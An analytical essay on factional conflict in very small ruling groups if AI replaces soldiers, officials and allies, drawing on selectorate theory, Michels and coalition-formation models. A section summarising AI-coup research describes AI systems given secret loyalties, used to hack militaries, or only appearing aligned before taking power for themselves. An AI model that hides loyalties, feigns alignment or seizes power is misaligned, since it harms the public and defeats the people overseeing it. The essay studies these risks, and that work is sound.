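# Factional conflict in very small ruling coalitions when AI replaces mass support

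## The claim that AI would end conflict among rulers

Every government depends on soldiers and police to carry out its threats, officials to collect its taxes and apply its rules, and workers to produce the wealth it spends. The most dangerous of these people to a dictator have often been the generals, ministers and party leaders closest to him, who can withdraw their support or turn the forces they command against him. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that AI systems could eventually do the work of all these people, and that a ruler with an AI army and civil service would have little to fear from anyone inside the state.

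Much of the discussion of AI replacing mass support concerns ordinary citizens, who would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. A ruling group that no longer needs mass support could also shrink to a handful of people, or to one person who commands AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions). Whether the plots and purges of earlier ruling groups would then stop depends partly on what AI can do and partly on why rulers fall out with one another.

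### Rulers and the people around them

Political scientists call the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power the *winning coalition*. A Fortune article (2026) on dictators who open up their economies describes one made up of party officials, military officers and other insiders who control the state. According to the article, a dictator whose reforms alienate these insiders risks a *coup*, which is an illegal seizure of power by people inside the state, usually with armed force or the threat of it. The *selectorate* is everyone who could in principle join a winning coalition. In a one-party state that reserves high office for party members, the selectorate is the whole party, while the winning coalition may be a few dozen people at its head. Selectorate theory holds that a coalition becomes more loyal as it shrinks relative to the selectorate, a relationship called the *loyalty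 norm*.

The other basic terms describe relations inside the ruling group. Imagine five generals who govern a country together, each with his own army corps.

A *faction* is a ruler or subgroup of rulers acting to gain power at the others' expense, such as two of the generals who secretly agree to arrest the other three. *Power-sharing* is an arrangement that gives a ruler's allies offices, income or armed force, and some way to enforce the arrangement. The generals share power if one of them becomes president and the other four keep their corps, so that they can march on the capital if he cheats them. A *commitment problem* is the inability to make a believable promise not to use power against a partner later. The president may offer his colleagues a safe retirement in exchange for their troops, and may even mean it, but once he has the troops, nothing forces him to keep his promise. *Personal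 rule* is rule by one person whom allies can no longer constrain or remove. The president reaches it when he controls all five corps and can dismiss his former partners.

### How AI could replace supporters

Considerable historical evidence supports the part of the argument about mass support. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and finds that rulers often extended the vote because they needed recruits for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars, and later an educated workforce. Automated weapons and automated work would weaken those needs, and with them much of the reason to share power with the population. The paper mentions coups in only one line, which suggests that AI could give autocrats a military advantage that makes coups less likely. The history it reviews does little to support that claim, because it concerns bargains between rulers and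 citizens. A ruler who no longer needs conscripts may still face a threat from the officer in charge of the drones.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply the argument to the ruling group itself. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber attack, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimate that if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. The danger they describe comes from *singular loyalty*, in which an AI system is openly built to obey one person or small group.

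According to the report, anyone who stages a coup today has to persuade troops to cooperate. Established democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots under one person's command would remove that obstacle. Loyal AI systems could also replace officials, who can refuse an illegal order, carry it out slowly or tell the press about it. Machines could do the jobs of workers who went on strike against the new government. Finally, the leader could replace the people who had helped in the coup. In the report's words, AI would allow the replacement of "all humans, including their closest allies, with loyal AI systems", and the result would be a more stable and less accountable hold on power than any earlier ruler has had. The ruler would then be the only human in the winning coalition.

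*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives a more general version of the claim. The paper examines whether an institution could preserve a set of values for millions of years with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It lists reasons why past governments were unstable, including foreign invasion, the ageing and death of leaders, and internal rebellion. It divides rebellions into two kinds. In the first, essential supporters of the state, such as the army or the security forces, launch the rebellion or let it proceed when they could have stopped it. In the second, the rebels are strong enough to win even though those supporters oppose them throughout.

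Finnveden and colleagues conclude that automation would eliminate supporter-led rebellion if AGI systems that share the institution's goal took over all its critical functions, because no human supporters would remain who could betray it. They argue that the institution could overpower rebels from the wider population, since it could run far more AI systems than there are people and, in the extreme case, assign one to watch each person.

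*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also concludes that leaders will gain the ability to prevent internal rebellion unless somebody deliberately constrains it. The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it looks, because Finnveden co-wrote two of them, Forethought published those two and the essay, and the essay explicitly builds on *AGI and Lock-in*.

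The reasoning about supporters is hard to fault on its own terms, since a ruler without generals cannot lose power to a general, but it is difficult to decide who counts as a supporter. *AGI and Lock-in* separates the state from the people who work for it. That separation is clear enough when a president faces a disloyal army, but much less clear for the five generals, who are the state and also depend on one another as supporters. Machines could replace every soldier in the five corps without changing the generals' positions or their reasons to expel one another.

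### What the claim takes for granted

Three assumptions do most of the work: the AI is aligned, it is aligned to one agreed will, and somebody already holds undisputed control.

*AGI and Lock-in* uses a fairly demanding definition of alignment, in which a system pursues the institution's goal competently and fails only by accident, never by choosing to destabilise the institution. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that anyone can build such systems today. They expect a solution to be feasible with enough time and money, partly because the institution could make do with AI of about human ability and use slow, expensive methods of testing. It could take this time because a dominant institution can stop everyone else from using faster, less reliable AI. Rulers who are still competing with one another lack that control, so any of them might deploy a poorly tested system to avoid falling behind.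 Davidson and colleagues describe one possible outcome, in which a leader stages a successful coup with AI systems that only appear to be aligned, and keeps power until the systems take it for themselves.

AI systems also need a goal to be aligned to, and several rulers may want different things. Finnveden and colleagues consider a technical version of this problem, in which many AI systems serve an institution with a complex goal. They lean towards having one central source interpret the goal and every other system follow its judgment, because systems that kept separate versions of the institution's values might drift apart and come into conflict. To avoid depending on a single interpreter, the institution could keep several and settle their disagreements before anyone acted on them. This procedure suits AI systems that start from a common goal, but the five generals would first have to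 agree on what the goal was and who could change it. Finnveden and colleagues regard agreement between different actors as a much larger obstacle to lasting institutions than cost, though they suggest, speculatively, that AI systems built to enforce a compromise might ease the commitment problem.

Even identical rulers might not share the same goals. Forethought illustrates the durability of an AI-based regime by imagining that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind or train a close AI imitation of it. He could then have filled the Politburo (the small committee at the head of the Soviet Communist Party), the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference such a regime could last indefinitely. But in *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues note that human goals are partly about oneself, so each copy of a person would seek its own happiness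 and the copies could end up in conflict. Copies that wanted only to see Stalin's policies carried out would not care which of them gave the orders, but copies that each wanted to be in charge would have a reason to fight. The real Stalin purged his own party in the Great Terror of 1936 to 1938, which killed around a million people, so copies of him seem likely to be a danger to one another. Finnveden and colleagues think that designers could modify the copies to reduce the problem, or avoid it by using newly designed AI. Those remedies help a ruler who is choosing subordinates, but they don't prevent conflict among human partners, who already have their own goals.

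The assumption of undisputed control is the easiest to overlook. The most confident conclusions in *AGI and Lock-in* apply to a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably aligned agents, and tries to hold on to its power. If two of the five generals control a third of the country's combat robots, nobody's dominance is uncontested, and those conclusions do not yet apply. As Davidson and colleagues point out, past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and control of a fraction of an automated army might also be enough for a faction to seize power.

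Much of *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how insiders could use AI against the government they serve. They might exploit a command structure that gives one official too much authority, hack the military's systems, secretly build a private force, or give AI systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve someone other than their apparent principal. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, the director of a US government AI project disagrees with the president over a foreign conflict and sends combat robots to surround the White House. So although AI would protect a ruler who had no rivals left, it could make rivals more dangerous until then.

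It is unclear how long that exposed period would last. Forethought argues that it could be fairly short, because leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, and then for forty. This argument depends on the leaders very probably staying in power for the first decade, but it is uncertain whether a ruling group could get through that decade without splitting.

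### From many supporters to none

The claim that AI ends conflict among rulers covers three different reductions in the size of the ruling group, and it may be true for some of them but not others.

When machines replace soldiers, officials and workers, the ruler still depends on a small winning coalition of commanders, ministers and perhaps company heads. The ruler has fewer people to satisfy, but each of them may control more. It remains to be tested whether a few supporters are more loyal than many or simply better able to act against the ruler.

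When a ruling coalition shrinks from a few people to two or three, no member is merely a supporter. Among three rulers, any two can combine against the third, and each knows it. Two rulers have no third party to recruit or appeal to, so their peace depends on whether either could win a direct contest and on what they can credibly promise each other.

The claim that AI would end conflict among rulers is nearly true by definition once a ruling group of two or three shrinks to one person with AI agents, because one person cannot form a faction against himself. But partners who are about to become unnecessary have a strong reason to act before the ruler does, so this final reduction may be the most violent. The claim also depends on the AI agents being as obedient as the ruler believes.

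Conflict at any of these stages can also have different results. A coup may replace one general with another while the army goes on governing. A whole regime may fall, as Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich did when it was defeated in war after twelve years. Or the policy that a regime was meant to preserve may change without anyone losing office. The dictators in the Fortune article changed course themselves when they opened their economies, and Forethought allows that even a world dictator might later change his views or give up power.

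Research on AI and long-term stability is chiefly about policy. Forethought considers the survival of values much more important than the survival of any individual or regime. From that standpoint, a coup by a like-minded rival changes almost nothing, though it matters a great deal to the ruler who is imprisoned. So even if AI could preserve a regime's values for a very long time, its rulers might still depose one another.

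In their discussion of ageing, Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. This suggests that the death of leaders matters a great deal. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. The two findings are compatible because Caplan's is about policy, while Sandberg's is about time in office. If Sandberg is right, other dangers remove dictators so quickly that not ageing would add little to their rule, and a ruler who hoped to govern for centuries would have to deal with those dangers first.

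No ruler has yet governed a state with AI systems in place of soldiers, officials and allies, so all the evidence is indirect. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the AI in their scenarios would need abilities far beyond those of existing systems, and von Knebel considers it unlikely that drones will entirely replace military personnel in the near term. Formal models and laboratory experiments can isolate the incentives of a small group, but they leave out most of what real rulers know and fear. The historical record covers real rulers, all of whom needed human subordinates. Tests of AI systems measure how obedient current models are, in settings very different from commanding an army.

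## Why rule narrows to a few, and what that does to loyalty

Rule by a few is much older than AI, and it has appeared even in organisations whose founders wanted to prevent it. The sociologist Robert Michels gave the best-known explanation in *Political Parties* (1911), arguing that large organisations always end up controlled by a small group of leaders. About ninety years later, four American political scientists developed selectorate theory, which explains what a leader who already depends on a limited number of supporters must do to keep them loyal.

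### Michels and the iron law of oligarchy

Michels drew much of his evidence from the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), a socialist party whose members were supposed to be equals. He was an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The SPD was a hard test for his argument because it existed to fight rule by the few and so had good reason to avoid it within its own ranks.

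Michels argues in *Oligarchy* (1970), a set of extracts from the book, that workers need to organise because each alone is defenceless against an employer. But ten thousand members cannot meet regularly, hear one another speak or settle every dispute together. They therefore choose delegates, whom they at first watch closely. Some early English trade unions appointed delegates in rotation or by lot. Among Italian farm workers, a league's representative could not open wage negotiations without written authority that every member had signed.

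These methods fail as the work becomes more complicated, because a delegate has to speak well, write letters and understand the law, so the party begins to train specialists. The SPD opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in the movement as soon as the course finished, and 40 had to go back to manual work. The officials come to understand the whole organisation, while ordinary members receive summary reports.

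After some years a delegate regards the office as his property. He can also silence his critics by offering to resign, since nobody else is ready to do the job. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after disagreeing with the rank and file about a general strike, and the voters re-elected all but three of them.

Michels concluded that the principal cause of oligarchy, or rule by a few, was "the technical indispensability of leadership". He also gave psychological causes: members felt grateful to old leaders and admired good speakers, and most were delighted that someone else would take the trouble to run things. He summed up the argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", which later writers call the iron law of oligarchy.

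Calling Michels's law of oligarchy "iron" overstates it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, democratic theorists have long questioned whether the tendencies he described are universal or inevitable, and critics such as the Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori reject his conclusion that organised parties turn democracy into oligarchy. A weaker version of the law has lasted better. Jacobin, though critical of Michels overall, accepts that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional officials.

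Michels described violent struggles among these leaders, usually between established leaders and ambitious newcomers. He thought that serious threats to a leader's position generally came from a rival group of leaders who had won over some of the members. The established leaders called their rivals demagogues and incompetents, restricted where suspect colleagues could publish, and claimed the right to approve parliamentary candidates. They also took over movements that might produce new rivals. When the leaders of the SPD and the trade unions realised they could not suppress the Young Socialists, they put themselves at the head of the movement through a central committee on which the Young Socialists had four seats and the two older organisations had eight.

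Leaders did cooperate against the members. Michels observed that they joined forces when the members were angry enough to endanger them, and that they always won such contests if they stayed united. In some districts, SPD leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, which he likened to a mutual insurance contract.

His law therefore explains why few people rule, but not why those few would generally agree with one another. In his account, leaders unite mainly because they all fear the members. If AI police and workers made the population harmless, the people at the top would lose that reason to stick together. The comparison with a dictatorship is loose, because an SPD official who lost a factional fight might have to go back to the factory, whereas a general who loses one may go to prison or be shot. Generals therefore have more reason both to avoid a fight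 and to strike first if they think one is coming.

### Michels's causes if AI did the administration

AI would affect some of Michels's causes much more than others, and expertise the most. An official's knowledge no longer makes him indispensable if an AI system can draft the budget, run the membership register and explain a legal dispute to anyone who asks. AI might also ease the problem of numbers. Michels doubted that better communications would allow a huge membership to assemble and deliberate, but an AI system could collect and summarise the views of a million people without an assembly. So AI administration could conceivably make an organisation more democratic.

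But for that to happen, the members would need to control the AI. Somebody has to decide what the systems may do, who can use them and whose instructions take priority, and that person could become indispensable the way the party secretary used to be. The psychological causes would remain too. A leader's habit of treating an office as his property doesn't depend on how much paperwork the office involves, and neither does the members' willingness to leave politics to somebody else.

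AI might also remove a constraint on leaders. The leaders of the SPD needed subscriptions and votes, so they had to at least appear to follow their members, and an ambitious newcomer could appeal directly to those members against the leaders. A ruling group whose AI systems did all the work and fighting would have less need to appear to follow anyone. AI administration could therefore weaken Michels's main explanation for oligarchy and still leave fewer people in power than before.

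### Selectorate theory

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow gave the fullest account of their theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues had presented a compact version of the mathematical model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002).

The theory reduces every political system to two numbers, the size of the winning coalition (W) and the size of the selectorate (S). Selectorate size varies enormously between countries. In *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk on the theory, the speaker contrasts countries where citizens vote with Saudi Arabia, where the royal family decides.

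Leaders stay in power by spending money on two kinds of benefit. Public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, benefit everyone. Private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and government contracts for friends, go only to the people the leader chooses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give an example in which a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If the leader needs ten supporters, dividing the money gives each one $100, so they prefer private goods. If the leader needs a hundred, each would get only $10, so they prefer the public good. Small coalitions therefore tend to produce corrupt government, even when the leader is no greedier than anyone else.

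Loyalty depends on what a challenger can offer. In each round of the model, the leader names a coalition and says how much public and private benefit its members will get. A challenger then makes a rival offer. Members of the selectorate choose between the two, and the winner provides the promised benefits for that round. The leader falls only if fewer than W members of the existing coalition stay loyal and at least W people support the challenger.

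The challenger can offer to spend the entire budget in the first round, which is more than the leader wants to spend, but he cannot make a believable promise about later rounds. The model gives every member of the selectorate some personal affinity with each possible ruler, based on anything from friendship to shared ideology. Everyone knows how well each member gets on with the present leader, but affinities with the challenger become known only after he takes office, when he rebuilds his coalition around the W people he likes best. Until then, every member of the selectorate is equally likely to be one of them. A person who helps the challenger into office therefore has a W in S chance of a permanent place in the new coalition, however important his help was.

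The present leader has already gone through this sorting, and the current supporters know they were selected. They can count on future private goods if they stay, while a defector gets one large payment and then only a chance of more.

### How much loyalty costs

A simplified version of the model shows how much the lottery matters. Suppose supporters care only about money and the leader provides only private goods. R is the government's revenue in each period, and m is the part the leader spends on supporters. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much people value a payment next period relative to the same payment now.

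A loyal supporter receives m/W in every period, which is worth (m/W)/(1 − δ) in total. A defector receives R/W once, and then has a W/S chance of receiving m/W in every later period. The leader has to make loyalty at least as valuable as defection, and the cheapest way to do so is to spend

m = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S).

The table works out three invented cases with δ set at 0.9. The numbers are illustrations and do not describe any particular country.

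| Ruling group | W | S | Defector's chance of a place under the next ruler (W/S) | Share of revenue the leader must spend on supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of a mass party | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Council chosen from a small court or high command | 5 | 10 | 50% | 18% |
| Five commanders whom any ruler would need | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The head of the mass party can keep 90 per cent of the revenue, because supporters who defect will almost certainly lose their places. On the council, a defector has an even chance of keeping his seat, so loyalty costs nearly twice as much. Any new ruler will need all five commanders, so they have nothing to fear from a change, and their leader has to match whatever a challenger offers.

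The last row uses the simple ratio, but the full model gives a different answer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use W/S only when W is no larger than (S + 1)/2. Above that level, the leader can survive with fewer than W supporters, because keeping S − W + 1 people loyal is enough to stop a challenger from collecting W. When W and S are both five, that means one person. Each commander then has only a one in five chance of being the person the next ruler chooses to pay, and in the simplified version of the model the leader can survive by spending about 2 per cent of revenue.

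A ruler may therefore have to pay the same five commanders a great deal or very little, depending on how he can lose power. The full model requires a challenger to assemble a complete winning coalition before he can take over, much as some parliaments can dismiss a prime minister only by agreeing on a successor. Under that rule, a single loyal commander can block the other four. But a real commander may be able to bring down the government by withdrawing his troops, even if no one has agreed on what will replace it. The simple ratio fits that situation better.

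Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect that if challengers did not need a full coalition, leaders would protect themselves by recruiting more supporters than they needed, so that several would have to defect at once. A ruler with only five commanders to choose from has no spare ones to recruit.

A small coalition is loyal when the selectorate contains many people who could take its members' places. If the coalition shrinks because the remaining members have become indispensable, the selectorate shrinks too, and the members have much less to lose by changing sides. This is the main complication for the idea that smaller groups are more loyal.

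### Juntas, monarchies and rigged elections

According to the theory, a leader does best with a small winning coalition and a very large selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe this as an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Because they can vote, almost all citizens can see that they have a very small chance of joining the ruling group one day, and those already inside can see how many people could replace them. Saddam Hussein gave every adult in Iraq the vote but depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

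His supporters would have been better off with a smaller selectorate. Members of a winning coalition always lose when it grows, because they become easier to replace and the leader can pay them less. A monarchy suits them better, since only a small court has any say and a courtier who changes sides has a reasonable chance of keeping his position. The theory thus implies a conflict within the ruling group over who is eligible to join it. A president who promotes unknown colonels to the high command weakens every general already there, even if he dismisses none of them.

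A ruler always prefers a small coalition. When it is very small, its members usually agree, because each newcomer dilutes their share of the rewards. Once it passes a certain size, however, they gain from adding more people, because a larger coalition improves their chances of a place under the next ruler and makes the present one spend more to keep them. They will then want to keep expanding it against the ruler's wishes.

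The 2002 paper mentions juntas only briefly, as an example of governments whose leaders depend on small coalitions. But it defines the selectorate of an autocracy as the people whose position, such as military rank, lets them make and break leaders. If only the commanders of the army, navy and air force can choose a president, the selectorate (S) is as small as a monarchy's, or smaller. By the theory's logic, such a junta should have weaker loyalty than a mass party with a rigged parliament, though outsiders might call both dictatorships run by a handful of men.

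In the model, a new ruler learns at once which members of the selectorate are closest to him, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues acknowledge that in practice this takes years. Until he has learned it, supporters can't be sure of keeping their places, and the coalition is relatively unstable. They use this to explain why an autocrat's risk of losing office falls over time, so that those who survive the first few years often stay in power until old age. This also matters for Forethought's argument that a secure decade could lead to ever longer periods of security, because the first decade would include the years when a new ruling group is least settled.

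### What happens as the coalition approaches one

The leader is outside the selectorate in this model, so W = 1 describes a dictator with one essential supporter, perhaps the head of the secret police, rather than one who rules alone. If ten people could do that job, the supporter has a 10 per cent chance of keeping it under the next ruler, and the price of his loyalty under the simplified formula is about 11 per cent of revenue. If he is the only person who could do it, his chance rises to 100 per cent, and the price rises to all of the revenue. Reducing the coalition to one member can therefore leave the ruler either very safe or at the mercy of that supporter, depending on how many others could replace him.

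Complete replacement by AI would correspond to W = 0. A leader in the model falls only when fewer than W supporters remain loyal, and there cannot be fewer than zero supporters, so a leader who needs nobody can never fall. This result only restates the assumption that the leader needs nobody. It does not explain how a leader gets from one essential supporter to none while that supporter can still try to stop this.

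The theory relies on an incumbent's promise to keep paying the people who are loyal now. That promise is believable because the leader has already chosen favourites and has no better option. A cheap and obedient AI substitute would be one. If supporters in the mass party from the table come to believe that the leader has a 50 per cent chance of replacing them for good after the current period, a small change to the formula shows the price of loyalty rising from 10 per cent of revenue to about 18 per cent, the same as for the council of five. If they think the leader is as likely to discard them as a challenger would be, the leader's advantage disappears and the price rises to 100 per cent. This extension is not part of the published model, but it follows from the same comparison between staying and defecting.

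The model also leaves out much of what members of a small ruling group can do to one another. Supporters have equal weight and receive equal private goods, and each chooses separately between the leader and a challenger from outside the selectorate. A supporter cannot seize the leadership for himself, and two supporters cannot agree to arrest a third and divide his share. The five generals from the earlier example could do both. One of them would have to be the leader, and each of the other four would be both a supporter and a possible challenger.

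The model also has no successful coups when everyone plays their best strategy, because the incumbent can always match the challenger's best offer and so never loses power. To explain differences in survival, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues separately conjecture that leaders with money left over can use it to buy loyalty in a crisis. This is plausible, but the need for a separate conjecture means that the model alone cannot settle questions such as whether juntas tend to shrink to one man, as the economist Gordon Tullock claimed.

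### Tests and criticisms

To test the theory, its developers measured W and S for many countries. They used Polity, a dataset that codes countries' political institutions, and built a five-point scale for the size of the winning coalition from four indicators, including how competitive and open the choice of a chief executive was. For the selectorate, they used an indicator of how each country selected its legislature. They report that income, growth, civil liberties, peace and spending on health and education all rise with W and fall with S, while corruption falls with W and rises with S. They also report that the two measures help predict the risk of coups.

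Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistics do not support these conclusions. Most countries with large winning coalitions are democracies, so it is hard to know whether a good result comes from the size of the coalition or from something else about democracy, such as a free press. Analysts can try to separate the two by comparing countries that are equally democratic but have coalitions of different sizes. In the working version of their article, Clarke and Stone accept that the theory's developers saw the need to control for democracy, but say that the developers' procedure had the same effect as leaving democracy out. This produces omitted variable bias, in which an analysis attributes the effects of one factor to another.

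The criticism is serious because the theory's most ambitious claim is that coalition size accounts for most of the effects people attribute to democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors replied in the same issue of the journal with new tests that tried to separate W from other elements of democracy.

The dispute is not very relevant to very small ruling groups, though. It concerns differences between democracies and autocracies, and a five-point scale that has to cover every government in the world cannot distinguish a coalition of five people from one of fifty. Even if Clarke and Stone are wrong, the tests provide very little evidence about what happens when five rulers become three.

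In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson make a criticism that bears more directly on small groups. They question whether W and S mean much in authoritarian systems that have no formal procedure for changing leaders, or have one that nobody follows. Parliamentary rules determine how many votes a prime minister needs, but a dictatorship may have no rule for how many generals it takes to remove the president, and the generals themselves may disagree about the number. Gallagher and Hanson also question how researchers have measured W and S.

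The usual defence is that a simple theory can be useful without being exact. *The Logic of Political Survival* openly sacrifices detail and precision to explain many kinds of government with the same two numbers. Gallagher and Hanson themselves used the theory in an earlier chapter (2013) as their framework for studying why some communist regimes collapsed and others survived. This defence works reasonably well for comparing broad types of government, but less well for a selectorate of five, where W/S is 40 per cent if the ruler needs two supporters and 60 per cent if he needs three.

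The uncertainty also affects the rulers, whereas in the model everyone knows how many supporters a challenger needs. A general who wrongly thinks that three corps are enough to take the capital may start a coup that fails, and a president who makes the same mistake may arrest someone who was no threat to him.

Another objection is that members of a small coalition often have power of their own. In the model, a supporter receives private goods only if the current leader includes him, so he loses a great deal if he is dropped. But an admiral may keep his fleet, and a party elder his reputation, after the president who favoured them has gone. Such people have less to fear from a change of ruler, so they are less loyal than the size of the selectorate would suggest. The theory could accommodate them by treating them as members of every likely coalition, but it would then have to drop its assumption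 that all supporters are interchangeable.

### Selectorate theory and AI

Applications of selectorate theory to AI have so far been brief and informal. One argument is that AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs, so governments will favour a smaller group and neglect everyone else. On the same argument, powerful groups will hurry to consolidate their position before an attack, because AI depends on centralised and vulnerable infrastructure.

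The theory predicts neglect, since a leader with a small coalition has little reason to provide public goods, but it does not predict a race to control AI infrastructure. The 2002 model holds the sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) fixed, and nobody in it fights to change them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ask which institutions each group would prefer if it could choose, and describe this as only a first step towards explaining how institutions change. Such a race may well happen, but the argument for it has to come from outside the theory.

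The informal argument is also mostly about W, with little about S. Applying the theory properly requires knowing who could replace each remaining supporter. An AI system that did a general's job would not be a member of the selectorate in the ordinary sense, because if it worked as intended, it would not expect private goods or consider a challenger's offer. It would be more like equipment that lets the ruler manage with fewer people.

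The effect on the remaining coalition members would depend on why the ruler still needs them. A finance minister valued only for his skill becomes easy to replace once AI has the same skill, so he has good reason to obey, provided he believes obedience will save his job. A partner who holds the only codes for a third of the country's combat robots is much harder to replace, and a rival trying to overthrow the ruler would need him just as much.

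## Models and experiments on ruling groups that can expel their own members

A *junta* is a small committee of military commanders that governs a state. In *Autocracy* (1987), Gordon Tullock conjectured that juntas rarely last and that one member usually ends up ruling alone. The example of the five generals suggests why. Three of them can gain by expelling the other two and dividing their share of the spoils. Two of the remaining three can then do the same to the third, and the stronger of those two can get rid of the weaker and rule alone.

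Selectorate theory leaves out such plots. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) built a model in which rulers do little except plot. They published a revised version in 2008 and addressed Tullock's conjecture directly in 2009. They argue that the purges can stop early because the generals can foresee where further purges would lead.

### The rules of the model

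Each ruler has a fixed amount of power, written as a number. It could stand for troops, money or followers, but brigades will do here. Everyone knows everyone else's number. Any set of rulers that holds more than half the power of the current group can expel the rest. If γᵢ is the power of ruler i, a set Y within the group X can expel the others when

(sum of γᵢ over Y) > ½ × (sum of γᵢ over X).

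Expelled rulers lose everything, including their brigades, and the survivors divide the benefits of office in proportion to their power. The smaller group then faces the same choice, with the threshold recalculated from the survivors' power alone. The game ends when no further expulsion can succeed.

The rulers also face a commitment problem because none of them can make a binding promise about the next round. A general who becomes strong enough to expel his last ally will do so.

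A ruling group is *self-enforcing*, meaning it will hold together, if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to expel the rest and self-enforcing itself. The test is recursive, because the answer for a large group depends on the answers for the smaller groups inside it. A single ruler is automatically self-enforcing.

Under this test, a majority that would later split does not threaten the coalition. The members who would be expelled in the later split can foresee it, so they will not lend the eventual survivors the brigades needed for the first expulsion. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute a coalition's stability to this instability of the majorities inside it.

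When a group contains more than one self-enforcing majority, the one with the least total power forms. Any two majorities have at least one member in common. The common members prefer the less powerful majority because their share is larger there, and the more powerful majority cannot act without them.

### Groups of two, three and four

Each general is named here for the number of brigades he commands. When Three and Four rule together, Four commands more than half of their seven brigades, so he expels Three. The same happens in any pair where one partner is even slightly stronger. A pair survives only if the partners are exactly equal, because then neither has more than half.

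With Five added, the group {3, 4, 5} has 12 brigades, so an expulsion takes more than six. No general has that many, but every pair does. Once a pair had expelled the third general, its stronger member would expel the weaker one. If Three helped Four to expel Five, his share would rise from 25 per cent to 43 per cent, then fall to nothing when Four expelled him. Three therefore refuses to join either of the others, and Four refuses to join Five for the same reason, so all three stay in power.

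The result depends on no general having more brigades than the other two combined. If the strongest had eight brigades instead of five, he could expel both of the others at once. Where no member is that strong, Acemoglu and colleagues expect groups of three to hold together and groups of two to split, and they infer that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

Suppose a general with ten brigades joins, making {3, 4, 5, 10}. The total is 22, so an expulsion takes more than 11, and Ten cannot act alone. But Three, Four and Five have 12 between them, and they already form a stable group. They expel Ten. He cannot save himself by finding an ally, because he would hold more than half the power in any smaller group that included him, and his allies know it. (With a fifth general of 20 brigades all five are stable until he dies, an example the economists apply to the Soviet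 Politburo.)

In {2, 4, 7, 10}, by contrast, the weakest member is expelled. The members have 23 brigades in total, so an expulsion takes at least 12. Four and Seven together have only 11. The table lists every smaller group with at least 12.

| Group | Brigades | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Two, Ten | 12 | Ten expels Two |
| Two, Four, Seven | 13 | Seven expels the others |
| Four, Ten | 14 | Ten expels Four |
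| Two, Four, Ten | 16 | Ten expels the others |
| Seven, Ten | 17 | Ten expels Seven |
| Two, Seven, Ten | 19 | Ten expels the others |
| Four, Seven, Ten | 21 | Nothing, because nobody has more than half and every pair would collapse |

Four, Seven and Ten expel Two because theirs is the only group that would stay together after winning. Two would have been useful to Seven as an ally against Ten, but in a group with Two and Four, Seven would have had seven of the 13 brigades, and neither of them could trust him with that majority.

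### Stable sizes and the loss of a member

When the rulers in the model are nearly equal in power, with differences just large enough to prevent exact ties, a group of two shrinks to one and a group of three holds together. A group of four or five shrinks to three, because any three members are a majority and could survive afterwards. A group of six also shrinks to three, because its three strongest members have slightly more than half the power.

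A ruling group of seven is also stable. Three members are too weak to expel the other four. Four, five or six could expel the rest, but their new group would then shrink to three. In any group of eight to 14, seven members form a majority and can expel the rest, so the next stable size is 15. Each stable size is one more than twice the previous one.

Five nearly equal generals would therefore lose two members and stop. Since the lightest stable majority forms, the two who go are the strongest.

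Groups whose members have very unequal power can settle at other sizes. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives the example of four rulers with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members together just outweigh the strongest, but if they expelled him, the member with 11 could then expel the other two. They therefore leave the strongest in place.

Under majority rule, a stable, or self-enforcing, ruling group always becomes unstable when it loses one member, unless only one ruler remains. If two separate stable groups merge, one of them will have more than half the combined power, barring an exact tie. It can expel the other and then hold together, so the merged group is unstable. A lone ruler always counts as a stable group, so adding one person to any stable group makes it unstable. If a stable group were still stable after one member died, adding him back would therefore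 make it unstable, contradicting the fact that the original group was stable.

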